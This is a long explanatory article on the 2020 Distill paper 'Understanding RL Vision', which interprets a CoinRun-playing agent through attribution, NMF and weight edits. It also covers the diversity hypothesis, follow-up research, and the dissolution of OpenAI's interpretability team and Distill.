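# "Understanding RL Vision" and the end of OpenAI's Clarity-era interpretability

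## The game, the agent and the method for looking inside it

"Understanding RL Vision", by Jacob Hilton, Nick Cammarata, Shan Carter, Gabriel Goh and Chris Olah, appeared in November 2020 in Distill, an online machine learning journal. It examines a neural network that plays a simple video game, CoinRun, and identifies which objects on the screen the network detects and how they affect its outputs. Hilton was the primary contributor, and Olah, who then led OpenAI's interpretability team, guided the project's direction.

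Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. The trained system is called the agent. Here the agent is a neural network, a chain of arithmetic operations whose many adjustable numbers, the weights, are set by training rather than by a programmer. Such a network can play very well without anyone knowing how it does so. Interpretability research tries to find out, but in the years before the article it had dealt far more with networks that classify images than with agents. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) noted this imbalance and released a collection of trained Atari agents to make research on agents easier.

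### CoinRun

Researchers usually trained and tested agents on the same levels, so an agent that had memorized its levels looked as good as one that had learned to play. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun to tell the two apart, and described it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

The game is a much simplified relative of Sonic the Hedgehog. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are stationary buzzsaws, enemies that move left and right, chasms with lava at the bottom, and boxes that the character can walk past or land on. The level ends when the character dies by touching a hazard, when it collects the coin, or after 1,000 timesteps. The only reward is a fixed bonus for collecting the coin, with nothing for speed or distance. Because the coin is always at the end of the level, heading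 for the coin and heading for the far right lead to the same place.

A program generates each level from a random seed. It first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. There are about four billion seeds, so an agent can meet a new level practically every time it plays. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a network on only 100 levels, it completed 99% of those levels and 67% of new ones. With an unlimited supply of training levels, it completed 98% of both training levels and new ones. The variety is limited to the layout, since the pictures of coins, saws and walls come from a small stock.

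At each timestep the agent receives a color image of 64 by 64 pixels, centered on the character. A single image doesn't show whether the character is rising or falling, so the game paints two small squares in the top left corner. The shade of the left square gives the horizontal velocity (black for full speed to the left, white for full speed to the right), and the shade of the right square gives the vertical velocity in the same way. An agent could also infer its velocity from several frames or from memory, but Cobbe and colleagues found that agents learned fastest when it was painted into the image. Hilton and colleagues used this original version of the game, not the slightly different one in Procgen, a later set of 16 randomly generated games.

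### The agent

The agent is a convolutional network. Each convolutional layer has several detectors, called channels, and applies each one at every position in the image. This produces a grid of numbers for each channel, showing how strongly it responded at each position. These numbers are the layer's activations, and they are the input to the next layer. The agent has five convolutional layers, the first with 16 channels and the others with 32. Three dense layers follow, in which every unit connects to every unit in the previous layer. The last dense layer has ten outputs.

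Nine of the ten make up the policy, which gives each possible action a probability. The actions are left, right, up, down, two diagonal jumps and three that do nothing, two of which are left over from other games. The agent picks its next move at random according to these probabilities, so it occasionally makes a move that has a low probability.

The tenth output is the value function, an estimate of future reward. Since the coin is the only reward, this is roughly the chance of finishing the level, discounted by a factor of 0.999 for each timestep it takes. If the agent is sure to reach the coin in 100 timesteps, the correct value is 0.999^100, or about 0.90.

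The researchers gave the network no memory so that they would never have to visualize several frames at once. It chooses each action from the current image alone. They trained it for about 2 billion timesteps, roughly eight times as long as Cobbe and colleagues had trained theirs. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which lets the agent play for a while, then makes actions more probable if they turned out better than the value function had estimated and less probable if worse, while limiting how far the policy can shift in one update. The trained agent fails on only about one level in 200.

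The authors started from IMPALA, an architecture that had already done well on CoinRun, and changed it to make it easier to interpret. For instance, they removed the shortcut connections that let information skip layers, and swapped the pooling operation, which shrinks the grids between layers, for one with smoother gradients. Cutting the convolutional layers from 12 to five seemed to make the most difference. With 12, the features that identify objects were spread over several layers and mixed with features that nobody could interpret, but with five they gathered in the third layer, which the authors label 2b. Nearly everything in the article concerns this layer. The authors say the changes did not noticeably reduce performance. But because they designed the agent partly to be easy to interpret, the same method may find less in a network that nobody has simplified.

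### Dividing the value among the activations

The central tool is attribution, which divides an output of the network among the activations that produced it. Researchers usually carry attribution back to the pixels, which gives a heat map of where the important things are in the image. Hilton and colleagues stopped at layer 2b, where each activation has both a position and a channel, so attribution can indicate what kind of thing mattered as well as where it was.

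"Understanding RL Vision" splits the network in two at layer 2b. The lower part, $A$, turns an image $x$ into activations. The upper part, $F$, turns those activations into the value, so $V(x) = F(A(x))$. The gradient of $F$ measures how much the value would change if each activation increased slightly. The obvious way to estimate how much each activation contributes to the value is to multiply it by its gradient.

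The trouble is that this uses the gradient at one point only, and the gradient may have been quite different on the way there. Integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deals with this by averaging. Start with all activations at zero, turn them up together in a straight line until they reach their actual strength, and average the gradient over the whole journey. Then multiply by the activations:

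$$\text{attribution}(x) = \left(\int_0^1 \nabla_a F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\, d\alpha\right) \odot A(x)$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the layer switched off) to 1 (the actual activations), and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The result is one number for each position and channel, and these numbers sum exactly to $V(x) - F(0)$, the difference between the value of this image and the value with the layer switched off.

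A toy case shows how averaging the gradient makes the credit add up to the output. Suppose $F(a_1, a_2) = a_1 a_2$ and the activations are 2 and 3, so the output is 6. The gradient at that point is (3, 2). Multiplying gradient by activation gives credits of 3 × 2 = 6 and 2 × 3 = 6, a total of 12 for an output of 6. Along the straight path, the gradient is $(3\alpha, 2\alpha)$, which averages (1.5, 1). Multiplying this average by the activations gives credits of 3 and 3, which sum to 6.

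The simple recipe can also give an input too little credit. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the recipe gives the input no credit, even though it caused the entire change in the output. Integrated gradients give it the full 1.

Hilton and colleagues approximated the integral with ten points, at $\alpha$ = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. This is fairly coarse, so the sum is exact only in theory. On the toy function, for example, a plain average over those points gives 3.3 and 3.3.

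The method also requires choosing a starting point, or baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one where the output is near zero, such as a black image for a classifier. With layer 2b set to zero, the agent's value was of the same order as its average value. The attributions therefore divide up something like how much better or worse than usual the situation looks, so "Understanding RL Vision" describes positive attribution as "good news" and negative attribution as "bad news".

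Sundararajan and colleagues chose their attribution method by axioms because no experimental test they could think of could distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network. The axioms still leave some room for judgment. If a function returns the smaller of its two inputs, and those inputs are 1 and 3 with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, while a rival method from economics splits it equally between the two. They concede that preferring integrated gradients here is somewhat subjective.

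Later work on language models supports using many gradients instead of one. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that single-gradient estimates can be very inaccurate, mostly because of nonlinear behavior later in the network. It treats integrated gradients as an accurate standard that takes a lot of computation, though this hardly matters for a network as small as the CoinRun agent. In *MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), attribution methods were among the best at locating the parts of a model that matter for a task.

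But averaging along a path creates another problem, because the path runs through activations that no real image produces. *WOMBAT* (2026), which tests attribution on molecule-reading networks with a known mechanism, traces some failures of integrated gradients to this problem. A partly interpolated input sets off a chain of small disturbances, the gradient spikes, and the method credits the wrong parts of the input. Ten sample points could easily miss such a spike, or land on it and exaggerate it.

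### From 32 channels to a handful of features

Attribution produces 32 numbers at every position of every frame, which is too many to watch. Hilton and colleagues compressed them with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which summarizes many channels by a few non-negative combinations of them.

"Understanding RL Vision" applies NMF to a large table of a layer's activations, taken from a few thousand well-spaced frames of the agent playing. The table has one row for every position in every frame and one column for every channel. NMF approximates it as the product of two smaller tables. The first lists how much of each combination of channels is present at every position, and the second lists how much of each channel goes into each combination. No entry in either smaller table can be negative, so combinations can add up but never cancel each other. Each combination is a direction in the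 layer's activations, or a feature, and it counts as interpretable if a person can say what it responds to.

Researchers had normally applied NMF to activations, but Hilton and colleagues found it more effective to apply it to value function attributions. Attributions can be negative, which NMF does not allow, so the researchers split the attributions into a positive and a negative part and stacked the two as separate rows.

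Using attributions helps because they take account of whether a channel's response made a difference to the value, while activations record only the response. A channel that constantly responds to scenery therefore contributes almost nothing to the table. With activations and 16 directions, the features include coins and buzzsaws, but also the left edge of a box, the top and right edges of the screen, and several ends of platforms. The network responds to all of these, often strongly, but many have little bearing on whether the agent will survive. With attributions and only four directions, the features are buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right.

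Both versions mostly gave directions close to a single channel, so NMF served more to pick out the few channels worth looking at than to combine channels.

### Naming the features

NMF gives each feature as a list of 32 weights, which doesn't show what the feature detects. The standard way to find out was feature visualization by optimization, which starts from an image of random noise and changes the pixels step by step to make the feature respond as strongly as possible. This often produces pictures of fur, wheels or eyes for networks trained on photographs, but for the CoinRun agent it produced clouds of color with no recognizable content in every layer except the first.

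The authors tried a good many remedies:

- They shifted the image about at random between steps, by more and by less than usual, which normally favors sturdier patterns.
- They penalized the garish colors that filled the middle of the pictures. The garish region shrank, and the pictures were no clearer.
- They aimed at other targets, such as an NMF direction, or the whole pattern of activations that a reference image produces.
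- They retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated sprites, and tried adding noise to the images.
- They experimented briefly with adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it.

None of this made a noticeable difference. "Understanding RL Vision" attributes this to how little visual ability CoinRun requires. The game has so few sprites that a network can recognize a coin by a small pattern of pixels and ignore everything else about it. This shortcut works on the narrow range of images the game can produce, but optimization searches all possible images, and the shortcut also responds to many that look nothing like a coin. The explanation fits what the authors say about varied training data and interpretable features, but it was proposed after the fact, and it is somewhat weakened because the random sprites did not help.

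The result was not a complete surprise, because Such and colleagues had already had mixed success with the same technique on Atari agents. For the submarine game Seaquest, one agent's output gave an image of what seemed to be submarines and a seabed, while another agent's outputs gave nothing legible. Later work gave reason to doubt legible images too. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered an image classifier so that all 512 units of one layer had nearly identical visualizations, without changing its accuracy. They also found that unaltered classifiers process these optimized images along largely different paths from natural ones.

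So Hilton and colleagues used real frames instead. For each feature, they found the places in their sample where it responded most strongly, cut out those patches, and labeled the feature by hand after looking at them. The advantage is that every patch shows something the agent actually saw. In earlier work, Such and colleagues used a similar patch finder to confirm that one unit in a Seaquest agent detected submarines.

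In CoinRun, the character is always in the center of the image and the velocity squares are always in the top left, so a feature can respond to unrelated things in different positions. "Understanding RL Vision" therefore also uses a version of the method that finds the strongest example separately for each position. This version showed that the coin feature also responds to the white velocity square that appears when the character is moving right at full speed.

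The examples that activate a feature most strongly can still give the wrong idea of what it responds to. Hilton later pointed to a feature that the article labels "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform". All its example patches contain buzzsaws, so the patches alone could not reveal that during play it often responds to platforms with no saw nearby. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) lists being too narrow for what the unit does as one of the two main ways labels fail, along with being too broad.

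### The interface and its oddities

"Understanding RL Vision" presents all of this in an interactive display. It plays back a run of the agent as a video, with the frame on the left, positive attribution (good news) in the middle and negative attribution (bad news) on the right. Each feature has its own color, and the size of a colored spot shows how much attribution falls there. Hovering over a feature in the legend isolates it. The display also includes a timeline, the network's outputs and the agent's actions, so a reader can stop when the value drops and look for the object responsible.

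The attributions are oddly sparse. In one frame that "Understanding RL Vision" shows, the ten largest combinations of position and feature account for more than 80% of the total, counting positive and negative amounts alike. This would make sense if the network recognizes objects by a few pixels. Sparse attributions also make a poor picture, so the full interface spreads them over neighboring positions, which makes the amounts easier to compare but the locations less exact.

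The second oddity appears when something unusual drives the outputs to extreme values. In one such frame, the network mistook the character for a buzzsaw, and most features received large amounts of good and bad news at once. A sizable share of the attribution in these frames often belonged to none of the features, and the interface shows it as a "residual". Part of the reason may be that NMF gives every frame equal weight, so rare frames hardly influence which features it finds. "Understanding RL Vision" offers no good explanation beyond that. It also reports attributions with an unexpected sign, such as a buzzsaw that counted as good news. The trouble with unusual frames is awkward because people looking for mistakes most want to understand those frames.

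Hilton and colleagues also had no known right answer to check their explanations against. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that this is the field's basic weakness, because without independent knowledge of how an agent works, an attribution map can look convincing and still be wrong. They cite experiments from 2020 in which researchers changed Atari games to test explanations drawn from heat maps, and the explanations often failed. Explanations also vary with the method used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between their explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Hilton and colleagues did have one test that does not depend on how a heat map looks. If layer 2b has a feature for buzzsaws, deleting it from the weights should produce an agent that runs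 into buzzsaws but otherwise plays as before.

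## What the article showed in November 2020

That test comes third in the article, after Hilton and colleagues use the interface to explain why the agent failed some levels and why its value estimate was sometimes wrong.

### Mistakes the interface explained

The failure rate of one level in 200 is approximate. The same agent failed 73 of the 10,000 levels that the researchers ran to test their edits, or about one in 140. The researchers looked at a few of the agent's failures, could usually tell what had gone wrong, and analyzed three of them step by step.

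In one level, a moving enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw and hid it while the agent was in mid-air. The network had no memory, so it had no information about the buzzsaw while it was hidden. By the time the buzzsaw reappeared, the agent had moved too far to the right to avoid it.

In another level, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, but stepped off a box instead and landed on an enemy. Pressing "down" immediately after "up" cancels a jump, but pressing it on top of a box makes the character step down.

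In the remaining failure, the agent jumped, and its landing platform went out of view below the bottom edge of the image. With the platform out of sight, the agent didn't move far enough to the right to reach it.

The agent failed at the hidden buzzsaw and the vanished platform because it had no memory. Hilton and colleagues add that bad luck in sampling actions from the policy often contributed.

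To find errors in the value function, they used generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the measure by which PPO judges actions in training. Each timestep has a surprise

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward, $V_t$ is the current value estimate, $V_{t+1}$ is the next one, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor of 0.999. GAE adds up the surprises from that timestep on, and each further step counts for about 5% less than the one before. A very high or low total means either that something unexpected happened or that the estimate was off.

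This search turned up a couple of cases where the network responded to an object that wasn't there, which "Understanding RL Vision" calls "hallucinations". In one of them, the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin, and the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single timestep. If it then returned to 95%, the surprise in that frame was 0.999 × 0.95 − 0.98, or about −0.03, so the action seemed to have gone badly although nothing had happened in the game.

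Hilton and colleagues do not say how much the wall contributed, but they use coins and long walls, which appear together at the end of every level, to explain why attributions sometimes have the wrong sign. Suppose the value ought to rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both splits give much the same estimates, so training does little to favor one over the other.

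In the other hallucination, the value function's output fell from 94% to 85% for one timestep. The character, gray-blue in that level, was crouching against a mottled background, and the network misidentified it as a buzzsaw. The frame also contained a real buzzsaw, but most of the negative attribution came from the character. Neither hallucination lasted long enough to change the agent's actions.

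These five explanations are believable, but "Understanding RL Vision" labels the failures as cherry-picked and gives no count of the failures its authors tried to explain and couldn't. It also doesn't report replaying a level with, say, the enemy removed to see whether the agent then survived. All five failures are errors of perception, memory or action, and none is an error about the goal. Neither search was likely to find an error about the goal, because the coin is always at the far right on ordinary levels.

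### Blinding the agent to a hazard

The weight edits were a stronger test, because they gave a prediction that the researchers could check by counting deaths. To blind the agent to a feature with direction $v$, Hilton and colleagues removed whatever part of layer 2b's activations points along $v$ before the next convolutional layer could use it. The matrix that does this is

$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

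where $I$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Suppose there are only two channels and $v = (3, 4)$. Then $\lVert v \rVert^2 = 9 + 16 = 25$, and

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \frac{1}{25}\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 12 \\ 12 & 16 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $P$ by (3, 4) gives (0, 0), so the feature disappears. An activation of (7, 1) is the sum of (3, 4) and (4, −3), which is at right angles to the feature. $P$ removes (3, 4) and leaves (4, −3).

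The researchers multiplied the weights of the next convolutional layer by $P$ once, at each position of its 5 by 5 window. This produced a new network with the deletion built in, so they didn't have to intervene while the agent was playing. Since the real directions were close to single channels, deleting one was nearly the same as disconnecting one of the 32 channels.

"Understanding RL Vision" reports tests of one agent made blind to buzzsaws and another made blind to enemies moving left, each on 10,000 levels. It also reports a test of the original agent on a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws, to show what complete blindness to them would look like. The table gives the percentage of levels each agent failed, by cause.

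| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited: buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited: enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

As expected from the feature's label, the buzzsaw edit raised deaths from buzzsaws about 34-fold and did not raise deaths from enemies. This is good evidence that the feature helps the agent avoid buzzsaws. It also confirms that the policy uses the feature, which the attributions could not show because they divide up only the value function, and the value function doesn't choose the actions.

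The enemy edit had a less specific effect. Hilton and colleagues write that their edits had no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities, but deaths from enemies moving right rose from 12 to 97 in 10,000 levels, far too large a rise to be chance. They point out that enemies can change direction, so an agent that ignores an enemy moving left may run into it after it turns around. That could well explain the whole rise, but the figures don't rule out that the deleted feature also helped detect enemies moving right.

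The edit to blind the agent to buzzsaws raised buzzsaw deaths by 12.39 percentage points, about 39% of the 31.83-point rise that complete blindness would have caused. Repeating the edit increased that share to around 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. Hilton and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which they did not find with their interface. One candidate is the feature labeled "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform", which they found by applying NMF to activations, but they do not report testing it.

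Both edits also made the agent worse. "Understanding RL Vision" lists as an open question whether editing can improve a network rather than only damage it. Both edits concerned hazards, and the article reports no edit that blinded the agent to coins.

### The diversity hypothesis

The article based its most general claim on a match between which layers were interpretable and what varies in CoinRun. Layer 2b, the easiest layer to interpret, locates objects, and the arrangement of objects is exactly what CoinRun randomizes. The game has few pictures, and the early layers, which process them, seemed to consist mostly of memorized color patterns. The game also has only a few simple rules, and the later layers responded to mixtures of objects that nobody could decipher.

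Hilton and colleagues therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to arise at any level of abstraction if and only if the training data is diverse enough at that level. If this is right, agents should become easier to interpret as researchers train them in more varied environments.

The reasoning for "only if" is that people can understand a feature only if it is fairly general, such as "coin". With few training levels, a network can do just as well by memorizing them, so training does not favor general features.

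"Understanding RL Vision" presents the "if" half more tentatively. Diversity alone can't be enough, because a feature must also matter to the task. For example, a network trained on a game with varied wallpaper need not learn to detect wallpaper. The article still predicts that this half will hold very often in practice, on the grounds that a lack of diversity is usually what stops a network from generalizing.

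"Understanding RL Vision" tested the idea by building the same interface for an agent trained on just 100 levels. The agent's value estimate rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that the network had memorized how many timesteps were left. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

They then repeated this with seven training set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels, training two networks for each. Two researchers independently rated eight features per network without being told how many levels it was trained on. A feature scored well if it consistently focused on the same kind of object and its effect on the value made sense. In the table, the figures for unseen levels are averages over the two networks, and the interpretability figures are averages over the four combinations of network and rater.

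| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 3.75% and 52.5% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6.25% and 22.5% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10% and 21.25% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 23.75% and 45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 53.75% and 90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75% and 90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70% and 96.25% |

Agents' performance on new levels and the interpretability of their features both clearly rose overall with the number of training levels, though not over the same ranges. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, the agents got noticeably better at new levels, but their features got no easier to interpret. Most of the gain in interpretability came between 3,000 and 30,000 levels, when the agents already completed at least 90% of new levels. The 16 Procgen games show a similar threshold for generalization. *Leveraging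 Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which Hilton co-wrote, found that agents need as many as 10,000 levels before they do as well on new levels as on the training levels.

The ratings are weak evidence. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of features interpretable and the other judged 8.75%. The blinding was incomplete, because the researchers could tell from a smooth value graph that a network had memorized its levels. They also found the work tedious and stopped once they thought the trend was clear, which favors the trend they had seen. Hilton and colleagues disclose all of this and call the results "primarily illustrative".

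The scoring rule also has a problem. A feature lost marks if it made the value depend on background objects. But a person might be able to say exactly which object the feature responds to, which would make it interpretable by the usual definition. A network that has memorized its levels will rely on such objects, so the rule itself creates some of the measured link between generalization and interpretability.

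The experiment varied only the number of game levels, not the pictures or the rules separately, so it provides little evidence about whether diversity has to be at the same level of abstraction as the features. "Understanding RL Vision" suggests two refinements based on failed attempts at feature visualization. A lack of visual variety seemed to make features harder to visualize at every level of abstraction, not only the lowest. Randomly generated sprites did not help, so what counts as diverse may depend on what the task requires.

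"Understanding RL Vision" also raises the question of whether memorized, hard-to-read features disappear when training is varied or stay in the network unnoticed. If they stay, methods like the article's will miss part of what a network does. Such features might explain how the edited agent still avoided some buzzsaws.

"Understanding RL Vision" calls the hypothesis "highly unproven". Its three reviewers were Jonathan Uesato, Joel Lehman (a co-author of *An Atari Model Zoo*) and one who was anonymous. On Distill's worksheet, reviewers rated from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supported an article's claims and how critically the article examined its limitations. The journal accepted conjecture if authors clearly presented it as conjecture.

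### Evidence since 2020

Nobody seems to have tested the diversity hypothesis directly since then, perhaps partly because few people worked on interpreting agents. About two years after the article, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda described it in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems, as one of the two main attempts Nanda had seen to reverse-engineer RL systems.

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, came closest. Carter and Olah, who had both worked on the CoinRun article, were among the authors. They trained a tiny network to compress a list of 10,000 numbers into two and then reconstruct it:

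$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

$x$ is the list, $h$ is the compressed version, $W$ and $b$ are what the network learns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each of the 10,000 entries is a feature, and it is zero 99.9% of the time. With few training examples, the network represented the individual examples instead of the features, giving each example its own direction in the two-dimensional space. These directions formed a regular polygon. With many examples, it represented five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. In between, the results were messy. The independent researcher Adam Jermyn repeated the experiment and found that the network switched to representing features once each feature had appeared in the training data roughly ten times.

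This suggests a possible mechanism for the "only if" half, since with little data it is easier for a network to store the examples than the features. Henighan and colleagues call the theory naive and don't know whether it carries over to real networks. They also found that the small-data networks looked messy when they searched for features but simple when they plotted the training examples instead. The CoinRun agent trained on 100 levels might likewise be readable to someone who looked for memorized levels rather than objects.

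A result on image classifiers supports the same conclusion. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained networks on images with random labels, which a network can only memorize. Networks that started from different random weights made different predictions on new images, whereas networks that generalize make similar ones. What a memorizing network learns therefore seems to be partly accidental, so there is less reason to expect it to match human concepts. But the study compared only the networks' predictions, not their features.

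Other work suggests that "diverse" is too imprecise a word. Going from 100 levels to 100,000 gives an agent both more examples and more variety, and these may have different effects. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) kept the number of training examples fixed and raised the number of object classes from 16 to 100. The networks memorized moderately more, which is the opposite of an earlier finding on a small image dataset.

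Value functions can behave like this too. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained agents on between 1 and 200 levels of each Procgen game and measured how much learning about one frame carried over to others. In most of the games, less carried over as the number of levels rose, which the paper interprets as more memorization. These level counts cover only the bottom end of the range in the CoinRun experiment, where interpretability did not improve either. Perhaps a little variety only gives a network more to memorize, and general features are useful only when there is a lot of variety.

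*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) gives some support to the idea that the level of abstraction matters. It used artificial data with a tree structure, from broad classes at the top to concrete details at the bottom, and added rare variants at different levels. The networks began to generalize at about the same time in each case, but they memorized later when the variation was in the classes than in the details. This result again concerns memorization, and does not establish whether anyone could interpret the features.

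The "if" half has less support, at least in CoinRun itself. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict the reward from two consecutive frames, using nearly 10,000 playthroughs. Their error on held-out data was about 0.04, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average. But the optimized images were unreadable, and Filan could not extract an accurate measure of the distance between the character and the coin. When Filan edited frames so that the character jumped up to a coin above it, the predicted reward fell from about 9.7 to below 0.5, although the correct reward was still 10.

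This did not test the hypothesis, because the networks had a different task and design, and Filan did not look for object detectors with NMF. A defender of the hypothesis could also reply that the coin always sits at the end of the level, so the data contained little variety in how the character reaches it. That may be right, but without an independent measure of whether data is diverse enough, it is easy to explain away a failure.

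Factors other than diversity also matter. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) planted unusual behaviors in language models and tested how easily interpretability tools could find them. Even when the behaviors were equally strong, the result depended heavily on how the researchers had generated the training data. The training method also made a large difference.

Anyone who repeated the CoinRun experiment today would probably want to replace the two raters with an automatic score. But Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that in many settings common scores of this kind don't distinguish a trained language model from one with random weights. Such scores are therefore unlikely to distinguish a network trained on 300 levels from one trained on 30,000.

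## How OpenAI's interpretability team broke up and Distill stopped

Few people followed up the diversity hypothesis, perhaps partly because the team behind it lost its leader within weeks of publishing the article. Olah led Clarity, OpenAI's interpretability team, from 2018 to 2020, according to a profile in Fortune (2026).

### The team's work on image classifiers

Agents were a sideline for the team. In March 2020 it started Circuits, a series of short articles in Distill, mostly about InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons. The team planned to work out what each neuron does and how the neurons connect. Distill's introduction to the series calls 10,000 a large number, but one that a group could tackle. A circuit is a small group of neurons and the weights that link them. In one circuit, the network detects left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combines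 the two, so it recognizes a dog facing either way.

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah, Carter and others combined attribution with dimensionality reduction to study image classifiers. "Understanding RL Vision" applied the same combination to a CoinRun agent. According to the article, the project began with the idea that there was a lot to learn from simply applying existing techniques to more models, with attention to detail.

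"Understanding RL Vision" analyzes its agent less thoroughly than the team analyzed parts of InceptionV1. For InceptionV1's curve-detecting neurons, the team worked out the algorithm from the weights and then built a small network by hand that does the same job. For the CoinRun agent, the paper identifies a buzzsaw feature and deletes it, but does not work out how the earlier layers compute that feature from the pixels. The paper calls its edits a primitive form of circuit editing.

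The article came late in the team's work, but several others followed it. *Visualizing Weights* appeared on 4 February 2021, *Branch Specialization* on 5 April and *Weight Banding*, the last Circuits article, on 8 April. ML Anthology's *Distill 2021* lists ten papers, five of them Circuits articles.

A sixth, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 4 March 2021), also came from this group. It described neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match images with captions. Some of these neurons respond to one concept in several forms. For example, one responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to his written name.

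These dates make the team seem to have lasted longer than it did. Peer review at Distill took roughly one to three months, so the authors had probably done much of this work before the end of 2020. The research on CLIP appeared after Olah had left OpenAI, but Olah later described it as work done there.

The Circuits researchers also acknowledged how little of a network they could explain. *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021) studied a striped pattern in the last convolutional layer of many image classifiers. When the researchers rotated the training images by 90 degrees, the stripes rotated too. They could not say whether the pattern was good or bad, or recommend any action. They also wrote that it was unclear whether understanding networks had yet helped anyone design better ones, and that small scale was a major limitation of circuits. Olah guessed in 2021 that the largest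 circuit the researchers had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The largest language models already had hundreds of billions.

### Who left and who stayed

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced in *Organizational update from OpenAI* that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. Amodei and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project, which would probably focus less on products and more on research. The announcement did not name the colleagues.

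Olah and Jack Clark announced on Twitter at about the same time that they were also leaving, according to commenters in *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The commenters also named Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Ben Mann and Tom Henighan as leaving. Henighan later led the experiments on memorization in tiny networks. The new project became Anthropic, an AI company focused on the safety of large models, with Olah as a co-founder.

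Carter had left OpenAI even earlier. The CoinRun article, published in November, credits Carter with advising on the interface "while working at OpenAI". By March 2021 Carter was at Observable, which makes tools for interactive graphics.

Much of the team stayed at OpenAI. The author list of Goh and colleagues' March 2021 paper places Goh, Cammarata, Chelsea Voss and Michael Petrov there, all of whom worked on Circuits. It gives no affiliation for Olah or for Ludwig Schubert, another Circuits author. The Clarity name was also still in use that month, when Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) introduced Goh as OpenAI's lead researcher on the project.

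But in August 2022 Hilton, who still worked at OpenAI, wrote that most interpretability research there had ended after the Anthropic split. Several members of Olah's former team were still at the company, but most of them no longer worked on interpretability. Hilton's statement is fairly strong evidence because he knew the work at first hand and listed the statement among those that most informed people would accept. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, had also reviewed a draft.

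The split seems to have hurt interpretability more than OpenAI's other work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The main alignment group outside interpretability had seven members at the time of the split. According to Hilton, four of them were still at OpenAI in 2022 and none were at Anthropic, though he warned that these numbers don't fully describe the split. By his rough count, OpenAI still had about 30 researchers working on alignment in 2022, compared with about 100 working on making models more capable.

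Hilton does not explain why interpretability stopped when several of the people who had done it were still at OpenAI. In the same account, Hilton says that OpenAI's leaders largely left particular research directions to the researchers, and that he expected the leaders to welcome talented people who wanted to lead new alignment work. If that is right, a line of research depended heavily on someone wanting to lead it, and interpretability may have faded because Olah had left rather than because management canceled it.

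### Why Distill stopped

Distill stopped for mostly separate reasons, although some of the same people were involved. Carter and Olah, its founding editors (Y Combinator, *Distill*), announced the journal in March 2017, when both worked at Google (Carter and Olah, *Distill*, 2017). They argued that traditional venues could not publish interactive diagrams, so people who made them got little academic credit. A peer-reviewed journal was meant to fix this.

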